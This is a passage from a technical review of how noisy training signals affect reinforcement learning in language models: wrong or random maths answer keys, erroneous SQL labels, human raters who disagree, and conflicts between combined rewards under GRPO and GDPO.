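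For Llama, however, the format reward added 8.4 points on Operation and the random reward added 8.8, though much of that improvement may have come from learning to present answers properly. Qwen's results also include exceptions to the rule. Random rewards raised its score on SynLogic by 8.7 points despite the poor fit, and incorrect rewards lowered its score by 4.4 points on a test of counterfactual reasoning that Wu and colleagues count as a good fit.

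Correct rewards gave the best result in every row, often by a wide margin. Where bad rewards helped, the gain still fell well short of what was possible.

### Many of the wrong keys were right

Zhu and Kang, in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked 20 randomly chosen answers that Shao and colleagues had used as wrong keys, and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the supposedly wrong answer was equivalent to the original key, but the checker had not recognized this.

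They then cleaned the whole set. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each problem. A symbolic checker compared these answers with the supposedly wrong key, and a GPT-5 judge looked for equivalent answers that the checker had missed. Zhu and Kang inspected samples of the judge's decisions by hand and found no errors in the last 100, which puts the error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence.

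This removed 16.4% of the keys and left 12,769 problems with wrong ones. That percentage is hard to reconcile with the first sample. If only 16.4% of the keys had been correct, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct keys only about 1% of the time. The true share may be higher, since Zhu and Kang describe their figure as a minimum.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned set and compared it with the same model trained on right keys. The model trained on wrong keys scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another American competition. It did no better than a model trained with the format reward. In the original experiment, the difference on MATH-500 was 5.0 points.

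The loss grew with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points when 10% were wrong to 9.8 when all were. Zhu and Kang found no harmless level of wrong keys. Wrong keys also shortened answers. On AIME problems, the average length fell from 1,343 tokens with right keys to 932 with only wrong ones.

Accuracy on a single attempt understates the damage. With several attempts per problem, the model trained only on wrong answer keys scored up to 6.1 points lower than it had before training. It had concentrated on its preferred answers and no longer found some correct ones that it used to find occasionally.

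Zhu and Kang trace this to how the wrong keys were made. They were answers the model already favoured, so it earned rewards easily. For example, if a model answers a problem with 12 in 40% of cases and with the right answer, 15, in 10%, a key of 12 gives it an average reward of 0.4 from the start, while the right key gives it only 0.1. In the study, the model's average reward was 149% higher with the wrong keys than with right ones, and its entropy was 9% lower.

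Changing the training method didn't help much. With half the keys wrong, Zhu and Kang tried five alternatives to plain GRPO, including DAPO. All five ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct keys. DAPO discards groups of answers that all get the same reward, but it keeps a group in which only some answers match a wrong key.

### How much the recheck explains

Zhu and Kang conclude that the earlier findings are invalid. Their recheck weakens the result for wrong answer keys, but the correct keys that remained may not account for the whole difference between the two experiments.

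The format reward can be used to check this because it uses no answer key. In the original experiment, the model trained with it scored 15.3 points below the one trained on right keys. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the format-trained model did at least about as well as the one trained on wrong keys, so it was at most about 9 points behind the one trained on right keys. Cleaning the keys can't have narrowed this gap, so other differences must have contributed, such as a learning rate ten times as high and twice as many steps. Isolating the effect of the leftover right keys would require a run on the original keys with Zhu and Kang's settings.

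The size of a gain also depends on the starting score, which for this model varies widely with the prompt. Adding one sentence about Python raised it by 15 points, and Shao and colleagues found that even meaningless placeholder text could raise it considerably. A model trained on wrong keys or random rewards is therefore more reliably compared with one trained on right keys than with its own starting point, because both trained models have had the chance to pick up the format and habits that score well on the test.

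The recheck does not apply to the 21.4-point gain from random rewards. That experiment used no answer keys, so correct keys could not have leaked into it.

### A random key is different from a random reward

Zhu and Kang tested random answer keys, which are easy to confuse with random rewards. They gave each problem a random whole number from 1 to 1,000 as its key and kept that key throughout training. The trained model scored 6.7 to 27.8 points lower than before training, depending on the test, and they stopped the run after two passes through the data because accuracy was collapsing.

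Suppose the right answer to a problem is 24, but the random key lists 617. The key consistently rewards the wrong answer, because 617 always earns a reward and 24 never does. Under a coin-flip reward, each answer earns a reward half the time.

The two rewards also produce different updates. With coin flips, the 16 rollouts to a problem almost never get equal rewards, so nearly every group changes the policy, but not in any consistent direction. With a random key, most groups change nothing, because even if all 16 rollouts gave different whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, there would be only a 1.6% chance that one of them matched the key.

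When one does match, it gets an advantage of +3.87, and the other 15 get −0.26 each, including any that give the right answer. J is slightly negative because only wrong answers earn a reward, and only occasionally. The formula for the sum therefore predicts a slow fall in accuracy.

Zhu and Kang do not explain why the fall was so steep. A batch held 64 problems, so on average at most about one group contained an answer that matched the key by chance, and each update depended on very few answers. A rollout whose final answer happens to be 617 is also likely to contain bad working. A wrong key based on the answer the model gave most often rewards an attempt to solve the problem, which may be why those keys did less harm.

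Most of these keys matched no rollout, but a few chance matches seem to have been enough to make the whole set harmful.

Clipping could not have helped in this run, because Zhu and Kang made only one update per batch. The policy being updated was always the one that had written the rollouts, so the mechanism that Shao and colleagues describe had no effect. Zhu and Kang's experiment therefore doesn't contradict the finding that coin-flip rewards can raise accuracy when clipping is active. It does show that two rewards can both be called "random" and have very different results.

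### Database queries with human errors

Researchers made the wrong maths answer keys on purpose, but Zhu and Kang also studied accidental human errors in a data set called BIRD. Each example in BIRD pairs a question in ordinary English with a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. A policy earns a reward of 1 if its query returns the same result as the stored one, 0 if it doesn't, and −1 if it leaves out the markers around its final answer.

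Such queries are easy to get wrong. If someone asks how many customers ordered something last year, a query that counts orders will count some customers more than once. If the stored query has this mistake, training rewards every policy that makes it and rejects every policy that avoids it.

Zhu and Kang took 600 random training examples. One author corrected each example and another checked the correction. They found errors in 372, or 62%. They then trained five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, once on the original examples and once on the corrected ones. They tested the models on a separate set of BIRD questions, about a third of which another group had already corrected.

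The models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower. With 62% wrong labels, this loss is about as large as the loss in maths with only wrong keys. Cai and colleagues' forward correction, using the known error rate, didn't help consistently and left the models 5.1 to 16.3 points behind. This is unsurprising, because the method assumes random errors.

Human errors may do more harm than the artificial errors in maths answer keys because people repeat their mistakes. The artificial errors have little in common across problems, but an annotator who counts orders instead of customers may do so in many examples, and a model can learn that mistake as a rule. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, a wrong answer shared by many problems did more damage than the same number of unrelated wrong answers. This explanation remains a guess because Zhu and Kang did not sort the errors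 by type.

Part of the improvement may have a less worrying explanation. Many questions in BIRD are ambiguous, and correcting them means choosing one reading. If the people who corrected the test made similar choices, the models may score higher partly because they follow the same conventions. The experiment is still more realistic than those with the maths keys, because it uses errors from a widely used data set and much larger models. Its main weakness is that the models trained on only 600 examples, going through them ten times.

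### Corrupted keys that did little harm

Rahman, Shen and colleagues reached a milder conclusion in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026). They trained Qwen and Llama models on maths, on science, and on puzzles about graphs and grids. For each model, they selected problems that it solved in some but not all of 16 attempts. Most experiments used 2,048 problems.

For each key to be corrupted, the model generated 96 answers, and the most common one that the checker rejected replaced the key. With up to 30% of the keys corrupted, accuracy in most settings stayed close to the level with clean keys. Qwen models still improved on maths and science when 70% of the keys were corrupted. Qwen on graph puzzles and Llama on maths and science deteriorated when at least 50% were corrupted.

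On maths, Llama's average reward during training rose almost equally fast whatever the share of corrupted keys. The model learned to give the wrong answers nearly as easily as the right ones, so its rewards did not show that its accuracy on new problems was getting worse. Qwen's rewards were lower when more keys were corrupted, so it was learning fewer of the wrong answers.

Rahman and colleagues explain this by memorization. When they trained models on eight maths problems with correct answer keys, Llama3.2-3B-Instruct came within 1% of its highest average reward after 55 steps. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps, but its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 29.7 points in that time, compared with 10.8 for Llama. A language model acting as judge also found that Llama's working often didn't support its final answer, even when the answer was right. A model can easily learn wrong answers if they don't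 have to follow from its working.

Fast learning was a bad sign here. Qwen learned more slowly because it relied more on methods that work across problems, and no such method produces all the wrong answers in the key.

If 70% of 2,048 keys are wrong, 614 are still right, which is about 77 times as many as the eight that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B needed for a large improvement. Qwen's progress with mostly wrong keys is less surprising if a few right ones are enough to bring out what it learned in pretraining.

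Llama needs more training problems, and Rahman and colleagues found that it required at least 512 to improve much on new ones. With half of the answer keys corrupted, it still had 1,024 problems with correct keys, but it got worse. The wrong keys must therefore have done harm as well as reducing the number of useful problems.

### Giving Llama a different background

Qwen and Llama differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't prove that pretraining explains their different results. Rahman and colleagues therefore varied the earlier training of a single model, Llama3.2-3B. They continued the pretraining of one copy on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then gave this version and the original supervised training on 43,500 maths prompts, using either full reasoning or final solutions alone. This produced four models, which they trained with reinforcement learning.

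With 70% of the answer keys corrupted, the original model made no meaningful progress after supervised training on either final solutions or full reasoning. The same model with extra pretraining improved modestly after supervised training on final solutions and considerably more after training on full reasoning. Whether the model improved despite the wrong keys thus depended on what it had learned beforehand.

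Rahman and colleagues conclude that supervised training on full reasoning is necessary and that extra pretraining only amplifies its effect. This fits their results with very few problems, but not those with wrong answer keys. With wrong keys, models improved only if they had extra pretraining, and supervised training on full reasoning increased the improvement.

The result agrees with Wu and colleagues' idea of fit, because the extra pretraining made Llama more familiar with maths. It also makes leaked test problems a less likely general explanation, although the 52 billion tokens of web maths could also contain some.

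### Comparing the two experiments with corrupted keys

Zhu and Kang disagree with Rahman and colleagues partly because the two papers use different baselines. Zhu and Kang report how far a model falls short of one trained on right keys. Rahman and colleagues describe Qwen as tolerating 70% corruption, meaning that it still improves on its starting level. A model can gain 20 points from training and still score 6 points lower than it would have with right keys.

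The results may hardly differ at low levels of corruption. Zhu and Kang measured a loss of 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys, which is seven or eight problems on MATH-500. Rahman and colleagues would probably call this close to the result with correct keys, so "no safe level" and "robust to moderate noise" can describe the same small loss.

Rahman and colleagues also defined a wrong answer as one that the checker rejected, and they describe no further check. Zhu and Kang found this weakness in the earlier data. If 16.4% of the corrupted keys were right here too, a nominal corruption rate of 70% would really be 59%, and a nominal 30% would be 25%. Qwen would then look somewhat more tolerant of wrong keys than it is, but the difference is too small to explain the whole result.

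The choice of problems probably matters more. Zhu and Kang's wrong keys came from problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, so the policy already gave the wrong answer often before training. Rahman and colleagues chose problems evenly across levels of difficulty. On many of them, the right answer must have been more common than any single wrong one, so the policy matched a corrupted key less often at first. This would explain why Qwen earned higher rewards from wrong keys in one experiment and lower in the other.

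Two differences in the training settings support the same conclusion. Zhu and Kang used a learning rate five times as high as Rahman and colleagues did, and no KL penalty, so their policy could move further from its starting point. But Rahman and colleagues went through their problems about 15 times, compared with three for Zhu and Kang, which should have made wrong answer keys easier to memorize.

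The results are harder to reconcile when nearly all the keys are wrong. Rahman and colleagues report that Qwen models still improved on new problems, while Zhu and Kang found that wrong keys worked no better than a format reward. Both could be true if Qwen's improvement came from better formatting and existing habits. But Rahman and colleagues did not include a format reward or a coin-flip reward in this comparison, so their results don't show how much of the improvement depended on the keys that remained right.

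## Human raters who disagree about the better answer

Two careful raters can disagree about which of two summaries or two pieces of advice is better, and there may be no right answer, whereas a maths problem has one even when its answer key is wrong. RLHF turns raters' choices into a reward and then trains the policy on that reward. Disagreement affects these two steps differently.

### From choices to rewards

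Raters see a prompt with two answers, A and B, and pick the better one. A second language model, the *reward model*, learns to give every answer a score that predicts such choices. Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes in this form:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

Here P is the probability that a rater prefers A, and a and b are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, P is 50%. P depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change P.

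Training adjusts the scores to fit the raters' actual choices, using the same cross-entropy loss as supervised training on contradictory labels. If a share s of the raters chose A, the loss is again smallest when P equals s. The gap between the scores is then

a − b = log(s / (1 − s))

The next table gives this gap for four splits. The last column uses the earlier formula for a KL penalty, with a penalty weight of 0.25 and a policy that starts with even odds.

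| Raters' choices | Reward gap | How often the best policy writes A |
|---|---|---|
| 95/5 | 2.94 | over 99.9% |
| 73/27 | 0.99 | 98% |
| 60/40 | 0.41 | 84% |
| 50/50 | 0 | 50% |

When raters disagree, the reward model gives the two answers closer scores, but reinforcement learning then amplifies the difference. The policy would write A as often as the raters chose it only if the penalty weight were 1. With a weight of 0.05, a 60/40 split produces odds of more than 3,000 to 1 in favour of A.

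With GRPO, the size of the gap between the reward model's scores for A and B may not matter, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. If a group contains only answers like A and answers like B, their advantages are the same whether the raters split 95/5 or 60/40. Unlike an inconsistent verifier, a trained reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, so the policy receives a consistent reward even though the raters disagreed. But real answers differ in many ways at once, and differences in other qualities can easily outweigh a small gap in one.

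Most data sets also don't have 100 votes on each pair. With a single vote, the formula would make the gap infinite. The reward model therefore has to estimate the split from choices between similar answers, and Lambert notes that trainers usually go through the data only once to avoid overfitting.

### Opposite tastes and careless raters

Suppose 60 raters always prefer a brief answer and 40 always prefer a detailed one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar example to distinguish ambiguous preferences from mistakes. Now suppose all 100 raters prefer the brief answer but carelessly pick the detailed one 40% of the time. Both groups produce a 60/40 split and a reward gap of 0.41.

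Agreement between raters can't distinguish the two cases, because two raters picked at random agree 52% of the time in both (0.6² + 0.4²). The difference shows only if the same people judge the same pair again. Raters with firm tastes then repeat their choice every time, while careless ones repeat it 52% of the time.

If the raters were careless, a policy that always writes brief answers gives everyone what they want. The same policy always gives 40 people in 100 the answer they like less if the raters had opposite tastes. Mixing the two kinds of answer 60/40 would do worse on average than always giving the more popular one, as with the contradictory answer key. The policy can satisfy both groups only if the prompt shows which group the user belongs to, just as a note about binary notation resolved the contradictory sums. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) tests models this way by asking them to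 answer for a stated demographic group.

A reward model can give the higher score to the answer that most raters like less, because firm preferences count for more than weak ones. Suppose 60 of 100 raters pick the brief answer 70% of the time, while the other 40 pick the detailed one 95% of the time. The brief answer gets only 44% of the choices, so the reward model scores the detailed answer higher.

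### How often raters agree

OpenAI's 2022 model InstructGPT was an early large-scale use of RLHF. About 40 contractors rated its answers, and OpenAI had selected them partly for their agreement on preferences. Those who labelled the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group did so 77.3% of the time.

Newer measurements of agreement are no higher, even with experts. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, had people from the relevant occupation compare pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them. They spent over an hour on each comparison and agreed 71% of the time. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), raters judged which of two arguments was more persuasive and agreed only 56.0% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. *HREF* (2024) collected four ratings for each pair of answers and found agreement between 59.5% and 74.3%, depending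 on the category of task.

If every pair of answers had the same split, with a share s of raters choosing the more popular answer, two raters would agree s² + (1 − s)² of the time. An agreement rate of 73% would then correspond to a split of about 84/16, not 73/27. The following table uses this formula to convert the agreement rates into splits and reward gaps.

| Ratings | Agreement | Equivalent split | Reward gap |
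|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, training data | 72.6% | 84/16 | 1.63 |
| *GDPval* | 71% | 82/18 | 1.54 |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | 56.0% | 67/33 | 0.72 |

Real data mix clear cases with close ones, so these are only rough equivalents. For persuasiveness, though, the estimate is close to the measured average majority of 65.2%.

These rates don't show whether raters disagree because their tastes differ or because they are careless. But *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want language models to use remembered information, asked ten raters to judge the same pairs of answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer as before in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called an answer much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

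A person with a fixed preference who picks the wrong answer 20% of the time would repeat a choice 68% of the time. Two such people with identical tastes would also agree 68% of the time, which is close to the rates for InstructGPT and *GDPval*. Much of the disagreement between raters may therefore come from people who would not repeat their own choices. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and the sample is small. The raters could also call two answers about the same, so some who changed their choice may have moved to a tie instead of choosing the other answer.

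### A reward model that confuses similar questions

*The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of whether a faulty reward model harms the policy. In that paper, "inconsistency" means a reward model's failure to tell similar prompts apart, not disagreement among raters. This report calls that failure a systematic error.

Shen and colleagues' benchmark, Contrast Instructions, pairs prompts that look alike but need different answers. For example, one prompt asks what RAM stands for in computing, and the other asks about ROM. A good reward model should score "Random Access Memory" above "Read-Only Memory" for the first prompt. It should also score "Random Access Memory" higher with the first prompt than with the second. They built the pairs from data on question answering, translation, summarization and paraphrasing.

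Standard reward models with 7 billion parameters picked the right answer for a prompt 53.6% of the time and the right prompt for an answer 49.4% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. A majority vote of three of the researchers was right about 82% of the time on both tests.

Shen and colleagues tried two fixes. ConvexDA makes five versions of each training example by replacing words with synonyms, then trains on one that differs strongly from the others instead of on the original. When the reward model scores an answer, RewardFusion finds very similar examples in the training data and averages their scores with the answer's own, giving closer matches more weight. Together, the fixes raised the two results to 57.3% and 54.1%, still far below the human level.

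They measured the effect on a policy without using either repair. They trained one policy with a standard reward model and another with a reward model trained further on examples in the benchmark's format. Human raters then compared the two policies' answers to 500 questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. The raters preferred the second policy's answer in 42.2% of cases and the first policy's in 31.1%, and were unsure about the rest. The average score for usefulness rose from 50.9% to 57.8%, while relevance and factual accuracy hardly changed.

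This is evidence that a reward model's mistakes carry over to the policy. It is weaker evidence about consistency in the narrow sense, because the standard reward model already gave the same score every time to a given prompt and answer. The extra training made the scores more sensitive to differences between prompts, which made the reward more accurate but not more repeatable.

A common test would not have revealed the fault. The standard reward model ranked answers as people did in 75.6% of ordinary test pairs, and neither the repairs nor the extra training noticeably changed this figure. One answer in such a pair is often clearly worse, so a reward model can rank the two correctly while making little use of the prompt.

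### Training on flipped preferences

More recent experiments reverse a known share of the raters' choices and then measure the trained model. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used choices between helpful replies in a dialogue and between summaries of Reddit posts. They tested each reward model by having a language model write 20 answers and selecting the one the reward model scored highest.

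They also trained policies by direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs neither a reward model nor rollouts. DPO adjusts the policy directly to make the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The table shows how often GPT-5, acting as judge, preferred the trained policy's answer to one from the model before DPO.

| Model and data | Reward model, 0% flipped | 20% | 40% | DPO, 0% flipped | 20% | 40% |
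|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, dialogue | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, dialogue | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, summaries | 81.3% | 76.2% | 63.3% | 73.9% | 65.4% | 54.5% |

Flipping 20% of the choices made the reward models 2 to 8 points worse, and flipping 40% made them 10 to 20 points worse. In one case, the highest-scoring answer was worse on average than the model's ordinary answer.

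With enough comparisons, random disagreement among raters should not change which answer the reward model scores higher. If everyone prefers A but 40% of the choices are flipped, A still wins 60% of the comparisons. The majority needs about 7 comparisons to lead by two standard errors when 20% of choices are flipped, and about 96 when 40% are. With too few comparisons, the reward model learns some preferences backwards and then repeats those mistakes consistently.

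Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) found a similar decline in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters by DPO on 19,852 comparisons and measured how often a judge preferred it to the same model trained without flipped choices. This rate is 50% by definition when no choices are flipped, and it fell to 45.9% with 10% flipped, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%.

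Their remedy gives each comparison a weight between 0 and 1. At a weight of 1, training uses the rater's choice as given, at one half it ignores the choice, and at 0 it reverses the choice. The weight falls when the partly trained policy strongly favors the answer the rater rejected. This method scored 53% to 55% at every flip rate, better than ordinary DPO on unflipped data.

This improvement probably did not come mainly from finding the flipped choices. The method lowered the weight of only about 30% of them, along with 11% to 13% of the unflipped ones. A rival method, PLC-DPO, did equally well on average, although its corrections fell on flipped choices no more often than they would have by chance. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no choices had been flipped. They may work mostly by stopping the policy from fitting doubtful comparisons too closely.

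Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on finding flipped choices. If each pair has one rating, with a 50% chance of having been flipped, even a method that knows the true reward gap d will misjudge a share 1 / (1 + e^d) of the cases. That share is 5% for a gap of 2.94 and 40% for a gap of 0.41, the same as the minority shares in the first table. A single vote for the less popular answer doesn't show whether it is a mistake or an honest minority opinion.

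Neither experiment trains a policy by reinforcement learning on a noisy reward model, so they don't show how much harm flipped choices do in full RLHF. A policy in RLHF could learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates, but selecting from 20 ordinary answers can favor overrated ones only to a small degree.

Random flips may also imitate human error poorly, because they reverse clear cases as often as close ones. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) made the chance of a flip depend on the example, and ordinary DPO still deteriorated quickly as flips became more common.

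Label noise can do damage that tests of how well a model predicts people's choices don't detect. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), adding label noise slightly improved one model's accuracy on such a test but made the answers it wrote worse.

### Disagreement as error or as information

Many developers treat disagreement as error and remove it. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), researchers dropped 15% of the samples in a data set because annotators could not agree on the better output. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a report on a family of reward models, offers evidence for filtering. When the training data mixed pairs with opposite preferences, the reward models tended to learn irrelevant cues, such as text format. Verified data with clear guidelines improved their results on every benchmark.

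The persuasiveness ratings give some support to this view. A language model agreed with the majority of raters 72.0% of the time, while two raters agreed with each other only 56.0% of the time. This would make sense if individual ratings vary randomly around a shared opinion. But a model whose preferences match the majority's would agree with them just as often.

Corrections for flipped choices can also treat disagreement as error. Wang and colleagues assume that everyone would prefer the same answer if nobody made mistakes. Their corrected loss improved most of the results in the table, and raised the Llama reward model's win rate on summaries from 69.1% to 77.5% when 40% of the choices were flipped. They recommend assuming a high flip rate when the true one is unknown. But if a trainer assumes 40%, the loss treats a genuine 60/40 split among raters as unanimous agreement, and pushes the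 gap between the two answers' rewards up without limit.

*Hidden Consensus* (2026) summarizes the opposing view that disagreement can come from an ambiguous question or from differing values, and that majority votes can under-represent some social groups. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) tested this by varying who rated the answers, which scale they used and how the researchers handled disagreement. According to *Hidden Consensus*, each of these choices can change how the trained model behaves.

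One way to preserve how much raters disagreed is to train on the proportion who chose each answer. A majority vote turns both a 95/5 split and a 60/40 split into a unanimous choice, while labels of 0.95 and 0.60 keep them distinct. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares the two kinds of label and also tests a reward model that predicts a spread as well as an average score. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) instead aims to match the model's range of answers to the range of human opinion. Ordinary reward maximization would not produce this match even with perfect proportions, because it favours the answer with the highest average score.

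A single score can't represent some disagreements. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Under the formula, A would have to score 0.69 above B, B 0.69 above C, and C 0.69 above A, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three the same score, as if nobody had a preference. *Lecture 8*, part of the material for Lambert's textbook, lists such circular preferences among the ways people violate the assumptions behind a single reward.

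*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) combines the two positions. It filters out logically inconsistent labels but keeps differences of degree, such as when one rater calls the worse answer normal and another calls it bad. This distinction is sensible, but those raters still agree on which answer is better, so it does not cover the hardest case, where raters disagree about that.

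*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions an assumption both sides tend to make, that every rater has a preference to report. Some people form one only when asked, and others choose without having one. The repeated ratings fit this account, since people who called an answer slightly better preferred it again only 58.6% of the time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* therefore tested models only on pairs where the rater had called one answer much better. This makes the test cleaner but leaves out the close decisions, where people are least sure what they want.

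## Graders that apply several rules or goals at once

A single grader can create the same conflict as two raters with opposite tastes if it rewards two goals and meeting one makes it harder to meet the other. Each reward may be clear and correct on its own, but the conflict appears when the training program adds them up.

### A short answer and a complete one

Suppose a user asks how to renew a passport, and the policy writes two answers. One is short but leaves out a step, and the other is complete but long. The grader adds 1 for brevity and 1 for completeness, so both answers score 1. Both advantages are therefore zero, and the policy learns nothing from the pair.

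Unequal weights break the tie, but the size of the difference doesn't affect the advantages GRPO computes. If completeness counts 1.1 and brevity counts 1, the long answer scores 1.1 and the short one scores 1. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns these scores into advantages of +1 and −1, the same as with weights of 10 and 1. If these are the only two kinds of answer, a slight preference for completeness trains the policy to write the long answer every time.

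The conflict is milder if the policy sometimes achieves both goals. Suppose it writes four answers: one short and complete, one only short, one only complete, and one neither. With equal weights, their totals are 2, 1, 1 and 0, and their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training favours the answer that meets both goals and treats the two that meet only one equally. The goals block learning only if no answer can meet both or the policy never writes one that does.

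### What GRPO loses by adding rewards first

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that adding rewards can also hide how much better one answer is than another. Suppose there are two rollouts and two rewards of 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 1, GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, it gives the same advantages, although the better answer now meets both goals. (The values are 0.71 rather than 1 because Liu and colleagues divide by n − 1 when they compute the standard deviation.) Ignoring order, the six possible pairs of totals produce only two different pairs of advantages.

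Ignoring the scale does no harm with a single reward, but when several rewards are added together, the total shows how many goals an answer met, and the division removes part of that information. The total also doesn't show which goals were met. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, proves that GRPO can't distinguish two mixtures of rewards that have the same total.

Liu and colleagues' remedy, called GDPO, normalizes each reward separately before adding:

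A = (r₁ − m₁) / s₁ + (r₂ − m₂) / s₂

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards of one rollout, and m and s are each reward's mean and standard deviation within the group. Totals of 0 and 1 still give advantages of −0.71 and +0.71, but totals of 0 and 2 now give −1.41 and +1.41. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards.

GDPO does not resolve the conflict between the two passport answers. The short one gets +0.71 for brevity and −0.71 for completeness, which again add up to zero. The same happens in a group of three answers where the first two meet one goal and the third meets the other. The advantages are +0.58, +0.58 and −1.15 for one reward and the opposite for the other, so all three sums are zero. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO gives non-zero advantages for this group, but that is true only for each reward separately.

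Separate normalization also gives more weight to goals that the policy rarely meets. Suppose that, of four answers, two are short but incomplete, one is complete but long, and one is neither short nor complete. GRPO gives the first three the same advantage. GDPO, before its final rescaling, gives the short answers +0.42 each and the complete one +0.73 (using standard deviations that divide by n). The extra weight may help with a difficult goal, but the trainer did not choose it.

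### Tests of separate normalization

Liu and colleagues first trained models to call software tools, with one reward for the right call and another for the required layout. Averaged over five runs, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 30.2% accuracy and used the right layout in 76.3% of answers with GRPO, compared with 32.8% and 80.7% with GDPO. They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, which does distinguish a total reward of 1 from a total of 2. Accuracy was 29.3%, but the model never learned the layout.

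They then trained three models on maths problems, with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on AIME, with the share of answers over the limit in brackets.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
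| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both goals, but neither method raised accuracy on AIME above its starting level. The models gave fewer correct answers as they learned to be brief, though the drop was smaller with GDPO. Across five maths tests and three models, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. Its accuracy was higher in ten, lower in four and equal in one, so Liu and colleagues' claim that it "consistently outperforms" GRPO is a little too strong.

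With both methods, the 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness reward fell at first. Liu and colleagues conclude that a policy tends to optimize for the easier goal regardless of how the rewards are weighted. Lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the 7-billion-parameter model's share of overlong AIME answers by no more than 1.3 points, but lowering it to 0.25 made a clear difference.

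GRPO's formula suggests one reason why moderate changes to the length reward's weight had little effect. If all 16 answers to a hard problem are wrong, their rewards differ only because of length, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the length reward's weight. On such problems, a weight of 0.25 pushes the policy towards short answers as strongly as a weight of 1. This can't be the full explanation, because moderate changes also had little effect with GDPO, which applies the weights after normalizing.

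Changing the reward itself worked better. Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to correct answers, which removed the conflict between the two goals by putting correctness first. A wrong answer then earned 0, a correct long one 1 and a correct short one 2, whereas a wrong short answer and a correct long one had both earned 1 under the original rewards. With this change, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO reached 57.7% on AIME, above its starting level, with 12.3% of answers over the limit. With GRPO, it reached 53.3%, with 29.2% over the limit.

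Such a decision matters most when one of the goals is safety. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training models to act as caregivers, notes that an answer that breaks a safety rule can still get a positive total advantage under GDPO. Suppose one of four answers is unsafe and gets an advantage of −1.73 for safety. If it is one of three answers that succeed on each of four other rewards, it gets +0.58 for each of those. The five advantages add up to +0.58, so training makes the unsafe answer more likely.

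Later methods look for conflicts between rewards before adding them up. *GD²PO* (2026) discards rollouts whose rewards disagree severely and makes smaller updates for prompts with many such rollouts. *GPDPO* (2026) also compares answers in pairs and counts a conflict when each answer is better on a different reward. The passport answers are such a pair. An answer that is both short and complete would beat either of them without any conflict. *GPDPO* reports that, late in one training run, the average correctness reward was 1.63 for its own method, 1.42 for GRPO and 1.40 for GD²PO. Discarding conflicted rollouts was no better than ignoring the conflict in that run, though one run is little evidence.

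### Written rules that contradict each other

Some developers write a document of rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, and use it in training. A judge model compares answers with the rules, and its verdicts become rewards. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) searched for situations in which the rules of such a document conflict.

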